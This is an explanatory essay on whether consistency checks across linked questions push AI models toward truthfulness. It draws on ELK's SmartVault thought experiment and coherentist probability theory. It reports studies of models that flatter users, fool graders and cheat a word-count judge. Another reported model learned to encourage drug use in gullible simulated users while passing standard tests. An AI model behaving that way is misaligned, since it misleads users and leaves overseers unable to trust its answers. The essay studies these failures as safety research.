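# Does pressure for consistency across many questions favour truthful AI models?

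## What is the argument that consistency favours truthful answers?

AI developers train language models partly on ratings from people, or from other AI models standing in for them, and this training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model can earn a high rating by being right or by only seeming right to the rater. One argument in AI safety research is that asking questions whose answers constrain each other could separate models that are right from models that only seem right. A model that answers from a single accurate picture of the world can answer them all without contradiction, whereas a model that tailors each answer to please the rater also has to keep its answers consistent with each other.

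The idea is much older than AI. In the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse a woman named Susanna of adultery with a young man in her garden. They tell the story together, and the assembly believes them and condemns her to death. Daniel then separates the two men and asks each which tree he saw the couple under. One names a mastic tree, the other an oak. According to a note in the US Catholic bishops' edition, USCCB's *Daniel, Chapter 13*, the mastic is a small tree and the oak a majestic one, so an honest mix-up is hard to believe.

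Daniel could catch the elders lying without knowing what had happened in the garden, by separating them and asking each the same unexpected question. But their story was consistent enough to convict Susanna until he asked about a detail they had not prepared. If they had agreed beforehand to say the tree was an oak, his question would not have exposed the lie.

### How ratings select a policy

Developers use ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes data on people's preferences as a proxy for a goal that developers cannot model precisely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, a set of scoring signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones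 less likely. Below, "feedback training" means training of this kind, and a "rater" is whoever does the scoring, human or AI.

After many rounds of training, the model has learned some rule for turning a question into an answer, which researchers call a policy. The policy is stored in a very large set of numbers inside the model rather than written by a person, and the ratings affect it only through the model's answers. Two policies that give the same answers to every training question get the same scores, even if they arrive at those answers differently.

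Under a truthful policy, a model answers from its world model, the internal picture of how things are that it uses to make predictions. Under a rater-pleasing policy, it gives whatever answer it expects the rater to approve. Both policies get full marks when the rater knows the right answer, such as the capital of France, but the rater-pleasing policy does better when the rater is mistaken. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this with a list of answers that people have marked right or wrong. If they mark even one incorrectly, the whole list fits "say what the questioner thinks is true" but not "tell the truth".

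Early training on human feedback had already produced behaviour that seemed right but wasn't. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was being trained to grasp objects but instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Because the researchers had noticed the problem, they could respond by adding visual cues to help raters judge depth. In a later case, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company withdrew it within days. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scoring used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been holding such behaviour in check.

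### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, presents the standard thought experiment on this problem. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes what the vault's camera has shown so far and a planned sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a sequence whose forecast looks good to people, then carries it out. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others swap it for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera, and they look just as good on video.

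The predictor could hardly forecast the picture from a tampered camera without representing the tampering somewhere. To draw out this information, the developers attach a question-answerer to the predictor's internal computation and train it on easy cases, where people can tell from the video what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two question-answerers that this training might produce.

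The direct translator reports what the AI's world model represents. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond in that record and returns the matching human category. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. On the easy cases the two give identical answers, so they have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ when a theft leaves no trace that a person could see. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

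The same contrast applies to ordinary questions, not just to the deliberately extreme case of the vault. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers an AI that trades stocks and is asked about its purchases. If it bought shares because it inferred a coming merger from signs of talks between executives, an honest policy would mention the talks. A policy of predicting what a person would answer would leave them out whenever a person could not have known about them. The post adds that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about AI safety expect to find some way to train the honest policy.

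Linked questions are one way to detect the difference, because the human simulator treats each video on its own. If two break-ins are nearly identical but only one leaves a visible sign of tampering, the human simulator reports tampering in that one and denies it in the other. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but the two look odd together, which is why Christiano and colleagues consider penalising such mismatches.

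### Ten questions about a bridge

A simpler case shows how many answer patterns consistency can rule out. Suppose a bridge can bear at most 65 tonnes, and someone asks a model whether the bridge can bear 10 tonnes, 20 tonnes, and so on up to 100. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. A bridge that bears a given weight also bears every smaller one, so the answers in a consistent pattern are yes up to some weight and no from there on. The switch can fall before the first weight, after the last, or in any of the nine gaps between, which makes 11 consistent patterns. Only one of them is true, the one with yes up to 60 tonnes and no from 70.

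Consistency therefore excludes 1,013 of the 1,023 false patterns, or about 99%. Each of the remaining ten is a consistent falsehood, a false account whose parts agree with each other, so comparing the answers within it cannot distinguish it from the truth.

The 99% is less impressive than it seems, because a model that pleases raters does not answer at random. If a single rater believes that the limit is 85 tonnes, the model pleases that rater by saying yes to every load up to 80 and no to the rest. This is one of the ten survivors, and the model reaches it without trying to coordinate its answers. But suppose there are two raters, a haulier who would like to send 80 tonnes across and a resident who doubts that the bridge can take 50. A model that pleases both says yes to 80 and no to 50, which is a contradiction.

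Asking about more weights doesn't help much either. With twenty weights, there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers and only 21 are consistent, so a random pattern almost never passes. But the number of consistent false patterns rises from ten to twenty. Different kinds of questions help more. For example, if a 70-tonne lorry cracked the deck last spring, a model that gives the limit as 85 tonnes has to deny the crack or give another cause for it, and that cause raises further questions.

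### The four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. True answers never contradict each other.
2. Tailored answers do contradict each other, unless something coordinates them.
3. Training detects the contradictions and penalises them.
4. Coordinating false answers costs more than reporting the truth.

If all four hold, a policy that tries to please raters either loses marks for contradicting itself or has to do extra work to avoid contradictions, so a truthful policy can get a high score more easily.

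Logic guarantees that truths do not contradict each other, provided the questions are precise. Two people could honestly give different answers to "Can the bridge bear 60 tonnes?" if one is thinking of collapse and the other of safety margins. But a truthful policy reports the model's beliefs, which can be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying in AI models, therefore compares a model's statements with the model's own beliefs. A model could pass such a test perfectly and still contradict itself, if it believes one thing about the bridge in one context and another elsewhere. Penalising contradictions would then penalise honest answers too. So the argument needs evidence that a model's beliefs on linked questions are at least roughly consistent.

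The argument assumes that tailored answers will contradict each other, which requires raters whose expectations conflict, either between one rater and another or within the same rater from one question to the next. If a rater has a consistent but mistaken theory, answers tailored to it will be consistent too, as they were for the believer in 85 tonnes. The opposing intuition is that facts are so closely connected that one falsehood forces others. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* gives the example of a man who claims to have been on a business trip, has to invent secret negotiations to explain the trip, and then has to keep the questioner from phoning his boss. The same essay concedes that not all lies spin out of control and that some liars are never caught. How far a falsehood spreads depends on how many questions people go on to ask.

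The premise about detection requires the most from the training set-up. Training has to include linked questions, and a person or program has to compare the answers, which doesn't happen when a rater gives a thumbs-up to a single reply. The penalty also has to fall on a false answer. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is false, but not which one. If a rater marks down the more surprising answer and that answer is true, the model learns to be more consistent by answering falsely.

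The most explicit recent defence of the claim that telling the truth is easier than lying comes from OpenAI researchers working on a method they call confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a second text reporting where it broke instructions or cut corners, and a separate score rewards that text for honesty alone. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) names as a key assumption that a truthful account is generally easier for the model to produce than a coherent invention that gets past the judge. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a numerical example in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might again fool the judge half the time, but honesty has the higher expected reward if the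 judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time.

Another test used a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to cheat by putting "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. During training, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the main answers. But the confessions, graded by the same judge, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

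This supports the premise, but under favourable conditions. The model was reporting on something it had just done, with the evidence available to it, and the judge had only one admission to verify. A report that nothing went wrong is much harder to verify, since the judge has to search the whole answer for faults. The bridge example is even less favourable, because a false limit of 85 tonnes takes no more effort to remember or apply than a true one of 65. To support the general argument, the premise needs a stated measure of effort, such as the computation per answer or the amount a model has to store, and a reason to think that the false account requires more by that measure. The comparison also has to include the work of translating the world model into human terms, which the truthful policy cannot avoid.

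### Where the pressure could come from

Raters could push a model towards consistency. A rater who reads "yes" to 80 tonnes and "no" to 50 in the same conversation may notice the contradiction and mark the model down, but cannot do so after seeing only one of the answers. Experiments would have to measure how often raters notice.

Developers could also build the comparison into training, using a program that asks the model all ten bridge questions and lowers its score whenever a yes follows a no. Such a consistency check needs no ground truth (a list of known right answers), and it stays equally reliable however many answers it checks. But it covers only the links that somebody has thought to include, and it doesn't lower the score for any of the ten consistent falsehoods.

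The remaining possibility is that training itself favours compact accounts, which a model can store in less space. All ten answers follow from one number if there is a single load limit, while ten separately tailored answers take ten entries. If training favours the shorter account, it disfavours contradictory answers even when nobody ever sees two of them together, so the argument no longer needs the premise about detection. It depends instead on which account is more compact. The model needs an accurate picture of the world anyway to make predictions, and a truthful policy can reuse it. But a model that has learned to predict people can reuse that ability as well, as *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out, and this may be simpler than building the machinery to put its own picture into words.

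## Is a consistent set of answers more likely to be true?

True answers to precise questions never contradict each other, but as the bridge example showed, false answers can be consistent too. The case for consistency could still rest on a weaker claim, perhaps that a consistent set of answers is more likely to be true than an inconsistent one, or that answers become more likely to be true the better they fit together. Philosophers have debated both claims for decades in work on coherentism, the theory that a person's beliefs are justified by how well they fit with each other.

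Coherence in this sense requires claims to support each other as well as be consistent. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, lists three claims that are consistent but give no reason to believe one another: this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a coherent example, in which a man was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. Each of these claims makes the others more probable.

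### Lewis, BonJour and the rival systems

The modern debate goes back to a 1946 passage by the philosopher C. I. Lewis about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". One such report is weak evidence, and the story itself may be improbable. But agreement makes the story more likely to be true, because a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, and several false witnesses would hardly ever choose the same one. Lewis compared such agreement to drawing one marble at a time from a very large lot and getting the only white one each time. Lewis also required each report to have some credibility of its own. This condition matters because a novel can be coherent in every detail without giving readers any reason to believe it.

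Laurence BonJour, who in 1985 defended a theory on which coherence justifies whole systems of belief, rejected the condition. BonJour argued that if the witnesses really are independent and enough of them agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth, even when everyone knows they are habitual liars.

The standard objection to coherence theories is that any coherent system of beliefs could have equally coherent rivals that contradict it. Coherence alone gives no reason to choose between them. Most influential coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as those that come directly from perception. In effect, they add a source of information from outside the system.

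### The witness calculation

Probability theory can settle much of the disagreement between Lewis and BonJour. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Two witnesses each name a suspect, and neither influences the other. Each witness is right 60% of the time and otherwise is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent people.

The chance that both name the guilty person is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance that both name the same innocent person is 9 × (0.4/9)², or about 0.018. So when the witnesses agree, they are right in 0.36 out of every 0.378 cases, which is about 95% of the time. With *n* suspects and witnesses who are each right with probability *r*, the formula is:

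P(right, given that two agree) = r² / (r² + (1 − r)² / (n − 1))

Agreement is much weaker evidence of truth when there are fewer ways to be wrong. With only two suspects, or a yes-or-no question, the same two witnesses are right just 69% of the time when they agree.

The reliability of each witness matters even more. The table shows the probability that the named suspect is guilty, again with ten suspects.

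| Each witness is right | One witness | Two agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20% of the time | 20% | 36% | 87% |
| 10% of the time (chance) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% of the time | 5% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

The second row is the kind of case Lewis had in mind, where several poor witnesses together make a strong case. When witnesses are only as accurate as chance, their agreement adds no support. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, works through a version in which twenty such witnesses all name the same man, and the man's probability of guilt stays at 10%. When witnesses are less accurate than chance, as BonJour's habitual liars are, their agreement makes the story less believable.

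Roche also explains why this seems wrong to many people. They assume that if they know nothing about the witnesses, each is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar. But with ten suspects, such a witness is right half the time, five times as often as chance, and two who agree are right 90% of the time. A witness with no credibility would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

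The calculation also needs the witnesses to be independent, meaning that once we know whether a claim is true, one witness's report must not help predict the other's. If the second witness always copies the first, their agreement leaves the probability at 60%. Even occasional copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If the second witness copies one time in ten, the answer they agree on is right 87% of the time. This falls to 70% if the second witness copies half the time.

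Witnesses can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If every mistaken witness picks the same innocent man, perhaps because he looks like the culprit, two witnesses who agree are right 69% of the time instead of 95%.

### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Two theorems show that a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility. Coherentists therefore can't have the general rule they would like, which would cover more than the special case of full agreement.

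Bovens and Hartmann give one of the proofs in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006). They consider sets of three claims, each reported by a different source, with all the sources equally reliable. Let *x* be the probability that a source reports its claim when the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so when the claim is true. A perfect source has *x* = 0 and a useless one has *x* = 1, and the reliability of a source is 1 − *x*. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities, before anyone reports, that none, one, two or three of the claims are false. After all three reports, the probability that every claim is true is:

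a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

They then compare two sets of claims, here called A and B.

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, reliability 0.9 | All true, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

With good sources, the main risk is that a single claim is false, which is more likely in set A. With poor sources, two claims can easily be false together, which is more likely in set B. So B is more likely to be true when the sources are good, and A when they are poor. But a measure of coherence depends only on the claims and how probable they are, not on who reports them. If it ranks one set as more coherent, that set will be the one less likely to be true at one of the two levels of reliability.

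Bovens and Hartmann find that if two pairs of claims are equally probable beforehand and their sources are equally reliable, the more coherent pair is more likely to be true, whichever existing measure of coherence is used. This rule fails once there are three claims in a set. They think the weakest of their assumptions is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, uses an even simpler case, in which two witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either completely reliable, with probability *r*, or a guesser. A guesser makes the claim with probability *h*, which is also how probable the claim was to begin with. After both reports, the probability of the claim is:

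(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

Suppose one claim starts with a 10% probability and another with 30%. If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, agreement raises the first to 93% and the second to 89%. The initially less likely claim ends up more probable because guessers would rarely have agreed on it. If each witness has only a 10% chance of being reliable, the figures are 33% and 45%, and the order reverses. Olsson proves that the same kind of reversal defeats any measure of coherence that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement. A measure that gives them all the same score avoids the problem, but it can't be used to decide which agreements to trust. Olsson points out that Bovens and Hartmann's example has a similar gap, since it doesn't rule out a measure that scores sets A and B equally.

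Several replies try to preserve some link between coherence and truth. According to Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that higher coherence goes with higher probability in most cases, on almost all the established measures. Other philosophers dispute the definition of independence, or want to hold more things equal when comparing two sets. Olsson warns that this could make the rule true by definition. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is missing.

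Roche's reply applies to plain consistency. If all of a person's beliefs are true, they must be consistent, so learning that they are consistent makes any one of them somewhat more probable. In Roche's example, the probability of a belief rises from 28% to 50%. But the argument guarantees only some increase, and Roche warns coherentists not to take much comfort in it. By similar reasoning, a belief would also become more probable if we learned that the person's beliefs are consistent and that the number of them is prime.

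The size of the increase is easy to calculate for a whole set of answers. Since true answers are always consistent, the probability that all the answers are true, given that they are consistent, is:

P(all true) / P(consistent)

For the ten bridge questions answered by coin flips, knowing that the answers are consistent raises the chance that they are all right from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 11, because random answers are almost never consistent. If the answers were going to be consistent whether or not they were true, the denominator (the probability that they are consistent) would be 1, and consistency would not raise the chance that they are all right.

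So the theorems allow that consistency can be useful evidence, but only when combined with some knowledge of how the answers were produced. The simulations give limited support for using consistency in training, because they describe what happens in most cases, while training searches for whatever scores well. If an unusual set of consistent but false answers scores better than the truth, training can select it even though most consistent sets are more accurate.

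### One network is not many witnesses

A language model's answers all come from the same weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so a thousand linked answers are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence. If the model has learned a false load limit for a bridge, the error will appear in every answer that uses the limit, and asking again will give little new evidence about the bridge.

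Questioning a model in separate conversations doesn't fix this. Daniel's method worked because each elder had his own memory, but two copies of a model share one. If that memory contains a false story that already includes the tree, both copies will name the same tree.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that, when several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

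Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. These studies compare different models, so they don't measure how much one model's answers depend on each other. But a single model's answers are probably no more independent than those of separate models, since they all come from the same system.

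Some of a model's answers may still be partly independent. For example, it could have learned a bridge's load limit from an engineering report and the story of the bridge's cracked deck from a local newspaper. If it reports both as it learned them and they fit together, that is some evidence for both. The agreement is no evidence if the model worked out one from the other or adjusted one to fit, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether it did.

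An invented explanation has the same problem. Suppose Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. The two claims fit badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a similar case to argue that coherence can rise while probability falls, because three claims together can't be more probable than two of them. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that Rick's report is also evidence, so the three claims can be more probable given all three reports than the first two were given only Jane's and Carl's. Their reply depends on Rick knowing something about Tweety. A model that makes up the penguin to reconcile its earlier answers makes them more coherent without adding evidence.

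### One false account or many tailored claims

Training has to favour one policy over another as well as judge answers, and consistency helps it favour the truthful policy only if the rival policy is less consistent. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be truthful or rater-pleasing, and that a truthful model would answer a certain set of linked questions consistently 95% of the time. If a rater-pleasing model would do so only 5% of the time, a consistent set of answers raises the probability that the model is truthful from 50% to 95%. If a rater-pleasing model would do so 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 51%.

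A model that tells each rater what that rater wants to hear is like the 5% case. Suppose 80% of raters believe something false, the other 20% believe the truth, and the model agrees with everyone. A random group of ten raters has an 89% chance of including both views, in which case the model will have contradicted itself. A developer who compares its answers across the group will therefore usually find a contradiction.

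But a model can also please raters by learning what they generally believe and giving everyone the same account, which is the strongest alternative to the truthful policy. People's beliefs about a subject are mostly consistent, partly because many of them are true and partly because people tend to correct the contradictions they notice. A model that accurately reproduces those beliefs will therefore be just as consistent, but it will also repeat people's errors.

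In the example, a model that agrees with everyone gets 100% approval, one that always gives the majority view gets 80%, and one that always tells the truth gets 20%. If the developer deducts more than 20 points for contradictions, giving everyone the majority view scores higher than agreeing with everyone. Telling the truth still scores 60 points lower than giving the majority view, and no penalty for contradictions can close that gap, because neither policy contradicts itself. If the majority had been right, the same penalty would have pushed the model towards the truth.

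The shared account has some weak points. For example, majority opinion can contradict itself even when no individual does. Suppose one engineer thinks a bridge's deck and cables are both sound, another trusts only the deck, and a third trusts only the cables. Most think the deck is sound and most think the cables are sound, but most deny that both are. A model that gave the majority answer to each question would be inconsistent, and it would have to settle on one account to avoid this. The human simulator in the SmartVault gives mismatched answers about two similar break-ins, and it could avoid the mismatch by predicting what a person who had seen both videos would conclude. In both cases the fix is a more coherent model of human beliefs, and those beliefs can still be false.

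Exposing a coherent false account requires information from outside it, much as coherentists needed experience to choose between rival systems. For instance, a developer might have measured a bridge's load limit, which most raters get wrong. A model that repeats the raters' view will contradict the measurement, and linked questions can reveal that its other answers about the bridge conflict with the measurement too.

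## Do the people who rate AI answers notice contradictions between them?

The main objection to the argument is that in ordinary training nobody compares the answers. The haulier and the resident from the bridge example would each read one answer, and neither would have any reason to mark it down. If contradictions don't lower the model's ratings, they can't push it towards the truth.

### What a rater sees

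Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the usual procedure. People evaluate a set of answers, and developers use the evaluations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They use the reward model because paying people to read every answer during training would cost too much.

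People usually compare answers to a single prompt. On Chatbot Arena, a public website whose votes supplied data for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, users type a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also showed raters two answers to the same prompt, because earlier research had found that raters agree more when they can see several answers. OpenAI's 2025 description of its own training also pairs one prompt with some responses and a set of scores.

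A rater who compares two answers to the same question can see that they disagree, but then has to prefer one of them. The rater doesn't see what the model said about a linked question, which probably went to someone else. If 1,000 raters split 100,000 prompts at random, 100 each, the chance that one rater gets both questions in a given linked pair is about 1 in 1,000. Even then, the rater may read the answers days apart and has to remember the first one.

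The reward model has the same blind spot. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is its score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the total score for two separate conversations is:

r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂)

Each term depends on one conversation only, so the highest total comes from picking the best-scoring answer to each prompt, whether or not the two answers agree. To penalise a contradiction, the developer has to add a term that depends on both answers:

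r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − c × (1 if y₁ and y₂ contradict each other, otherwise 0)

Without that term, any pressure for consistency across conversations must come from something other than the ratings, such as a tendency for training to produce simple policies.

Within one conversation, however, a rater or reward model that is given the whole exchange can detect when the model's fifth reply contradicts its second. Users sometimes notice too. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students using ChatGPT, has a category for replies that are wrong, contradictory or off-target, and according to its coding guide, students often catch these replies and push back. That reaction affects training only if it becomes a score, for instance when a student clicks thumbs-down and the developer uses the click.

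Penalising every contradiction within a conversation would also be a mistake. In some of the replies in the student study, ChatGPT admits an error in a calculation and offers to redo it. If a grader marked down the new answer for contradicting the old one, the model would learn to stick to its first mistake. The penalty therefore has to exempt changes that the model acknowledges, although a model could abuse that exemption by apologising and switching to whatever the user seems to want.

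### The odds of being caught

It takes few comparisons to find out that a model contradicts itself. If 1% of linked pairs of answers contain a contradiction, checking 100 random pairs has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of finding at least one. With 300 pairs, the chance is about 95%. People who read the same answers one at a time would find none of these contradictions, however many they read.

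Training is more demanding, because raters have to catch contradictions often enough that pleasing falsehoods don't earn more reward than the truth. Suppose a falsehood earns 0.1 more reward than the truth, but carries a penalty of 1 if a rater catches the contradiction. If the chance of that is *p*, the falsehood gains 0.1 − *p* on average, so training favours it when *p* is below 10%. In general, the break-even chance is the gain divided by the penalty.

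A gain of 0.1 is modest. Developers often turn comparisons into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of 0.1 means that raters prefer the false answer 52.5% of the time. If they prefer it 73% of the time, the lead is about 1, and a penalty of 1 would cancel that lead only if nearly every such falsehood were caught.

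The chance of being caught is the product of three rates: how often anyone compares the answer with a linked one, how often the two contradict each other, and how often the grader notices the contradiction. The table uses invented figures, with a gain of 0.1 and a penalty of 1.

| Share of answers compared | False answer contradicts the linked one | Grader notices | Chance of being caught | Average gain from the falsehood |
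|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 80% | 0.4% | +0.096 |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 8% | +0.02 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | −0.10 |
| 100% | 5% | 80% | 4% | +0.06 |

In the first three rows, the developer can stop the model from benefiting from the falsehood by comparing more answers. In the last row, the false account is mostly consistent, and the model still benefits from it even when the developer compares all the answers.

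A developer could raise the penalty instead. In the first row, a penalty above 25 would be enough. But a larger penalty works only if the grader flags false answers more often than true ones. The grader can also flag truthful answers, either because the model's beliefs are muddled or because the grader misreads a difference in wording. If it flags 4% of both truthful and false answers, the penalties cancel out and the false answers still score higher, however large the penalty is.

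### Contradictions within a single answer

Raters rarely see linked answers together, so most of the evidence about what they penalise concerns faults within a single answer. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a separate group to mark ten types of error in the same answers. The 900 texts were mainly news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

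Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misstating information from the request, which Hosking and colleagues call "inconsistency". They recorded separately whether an answer contradicted itself, but the raters judged this unreliably. As an attention check, the researchers paired some prompts with answers to different prompts. Raters reported more self-contradiction in these answers, although whether a text contradicts itself does not depend on the prompt. They seem to have decided that the answers were bad and then found faults to match.

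A second experiment varied the tone of the answers. Raters missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive, but assertiveness did not significantly change how often they reported contradictions. A confident tone may therefore hide false claims better than contradictions. The models in these experiments date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, whose errors are presumably harder to spot.

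Wen and colleagues studied the effect of training a model against such judgements. In their main task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different reward models, then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. No evaluator saw the same question twice, since people might judge it better the second time.

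Training made evaluators approve the answers more often without making the answers noticeably more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

The model's arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent after training. Before training, they often contradicted themselves. In one case the model began by arguing for option A and ended up arguing for option B, which evaluators easily spotted. This finding comes from reading examples rather than from a count, but it is what we would expect if raters penalise visible contradictions but cannot check the facts.

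The experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, so the language model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models never saw the stories, so they couldn't have recognised a right answer either. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

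They reran one of the three settings with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but withheld the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would have accepted from the corrected model. Wen and colleagues say in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

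Chandna and colleagues are right that the original figures are weak evidence about a well-run training process. But the flaw makes the experiment more informative about consistency, because a reward model with no access to the story can only judge how an argument reads, including whether it contradicts itself. Training with that reward model made the model's false arguments more consistent but its answers no more accurate. Once the reward model could compare an argument with the story, training improved accuracy.

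### Different answers for different people

Raters are even less likely to notice a contradiction if the model gives each person a different account. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that a language model could give every user a unique account of the same topic. A newspaper can't do this, because all its readers see the same page.

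Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how such behaviour can arise from training. They used AI models to simulate users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and trained a small language model on the results. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most simulated users rewarded sensible advice. A few, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement.

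Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would see mostly good ones.

Comparing conversations would work much better. If two users are chosen at random, there is a 3.9% chance that exactly one of them belongs to the susceptible 2%. Among 100 random pairs, the chance of at least one such mismatch is 98%. But the developer would have to give the model the same problem on behalf of both users and compare the replies, which raters can't do when they see only one conversation. Some researchers go further and train models to ignore cues about who is asking.

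Advice can reasonably differ from person to person, so not every mismatch between answers is a fault. A doctor might recommend exercise to one patient and rest to another. Answers to factual questions are easier to compare, because a fact such as a bridge's load limit doesn't depend on who asks.

A model has less opportunity to tailor its answers to paid raters than to users. As Williams and colleagues note, the model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. The main exception is raters who chat with the model themselves and reveal something about their views. A prompt can also reveal the asker's views. In another of the simulated settings, users asked political questions, and the model inferred their opinions from the wording and agreed with them.

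A model that can't tell raters apart therefore has a stronger incentive to give them all the same popular account. Even if that account is false, better cross-checking would reveal few contradictions to penalise.

### When people see both answers

People do react when shown a contradiction. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people to read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, while others named Germany and gave matching details about German universities. People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the material better. The effects were stronger with two passages than with three.

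This is close to what a training penalty requires, since people lowered their opinion of the source without already knowing the answer. But the contradiction was easy to notice because the passages answered the same question, appeared side by side and named different countries. A reader who learns in one conversation that a bridge can bear 85 tonnes, and in another that a 70-tonne lorry cracked its deck, has to work out that the claims conflict.

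Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. In one exchange, ChatGPT gave 2008 as the year Tesla launched its first car and later changed it to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. In another exchange, ChatGPT answered that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted twice.

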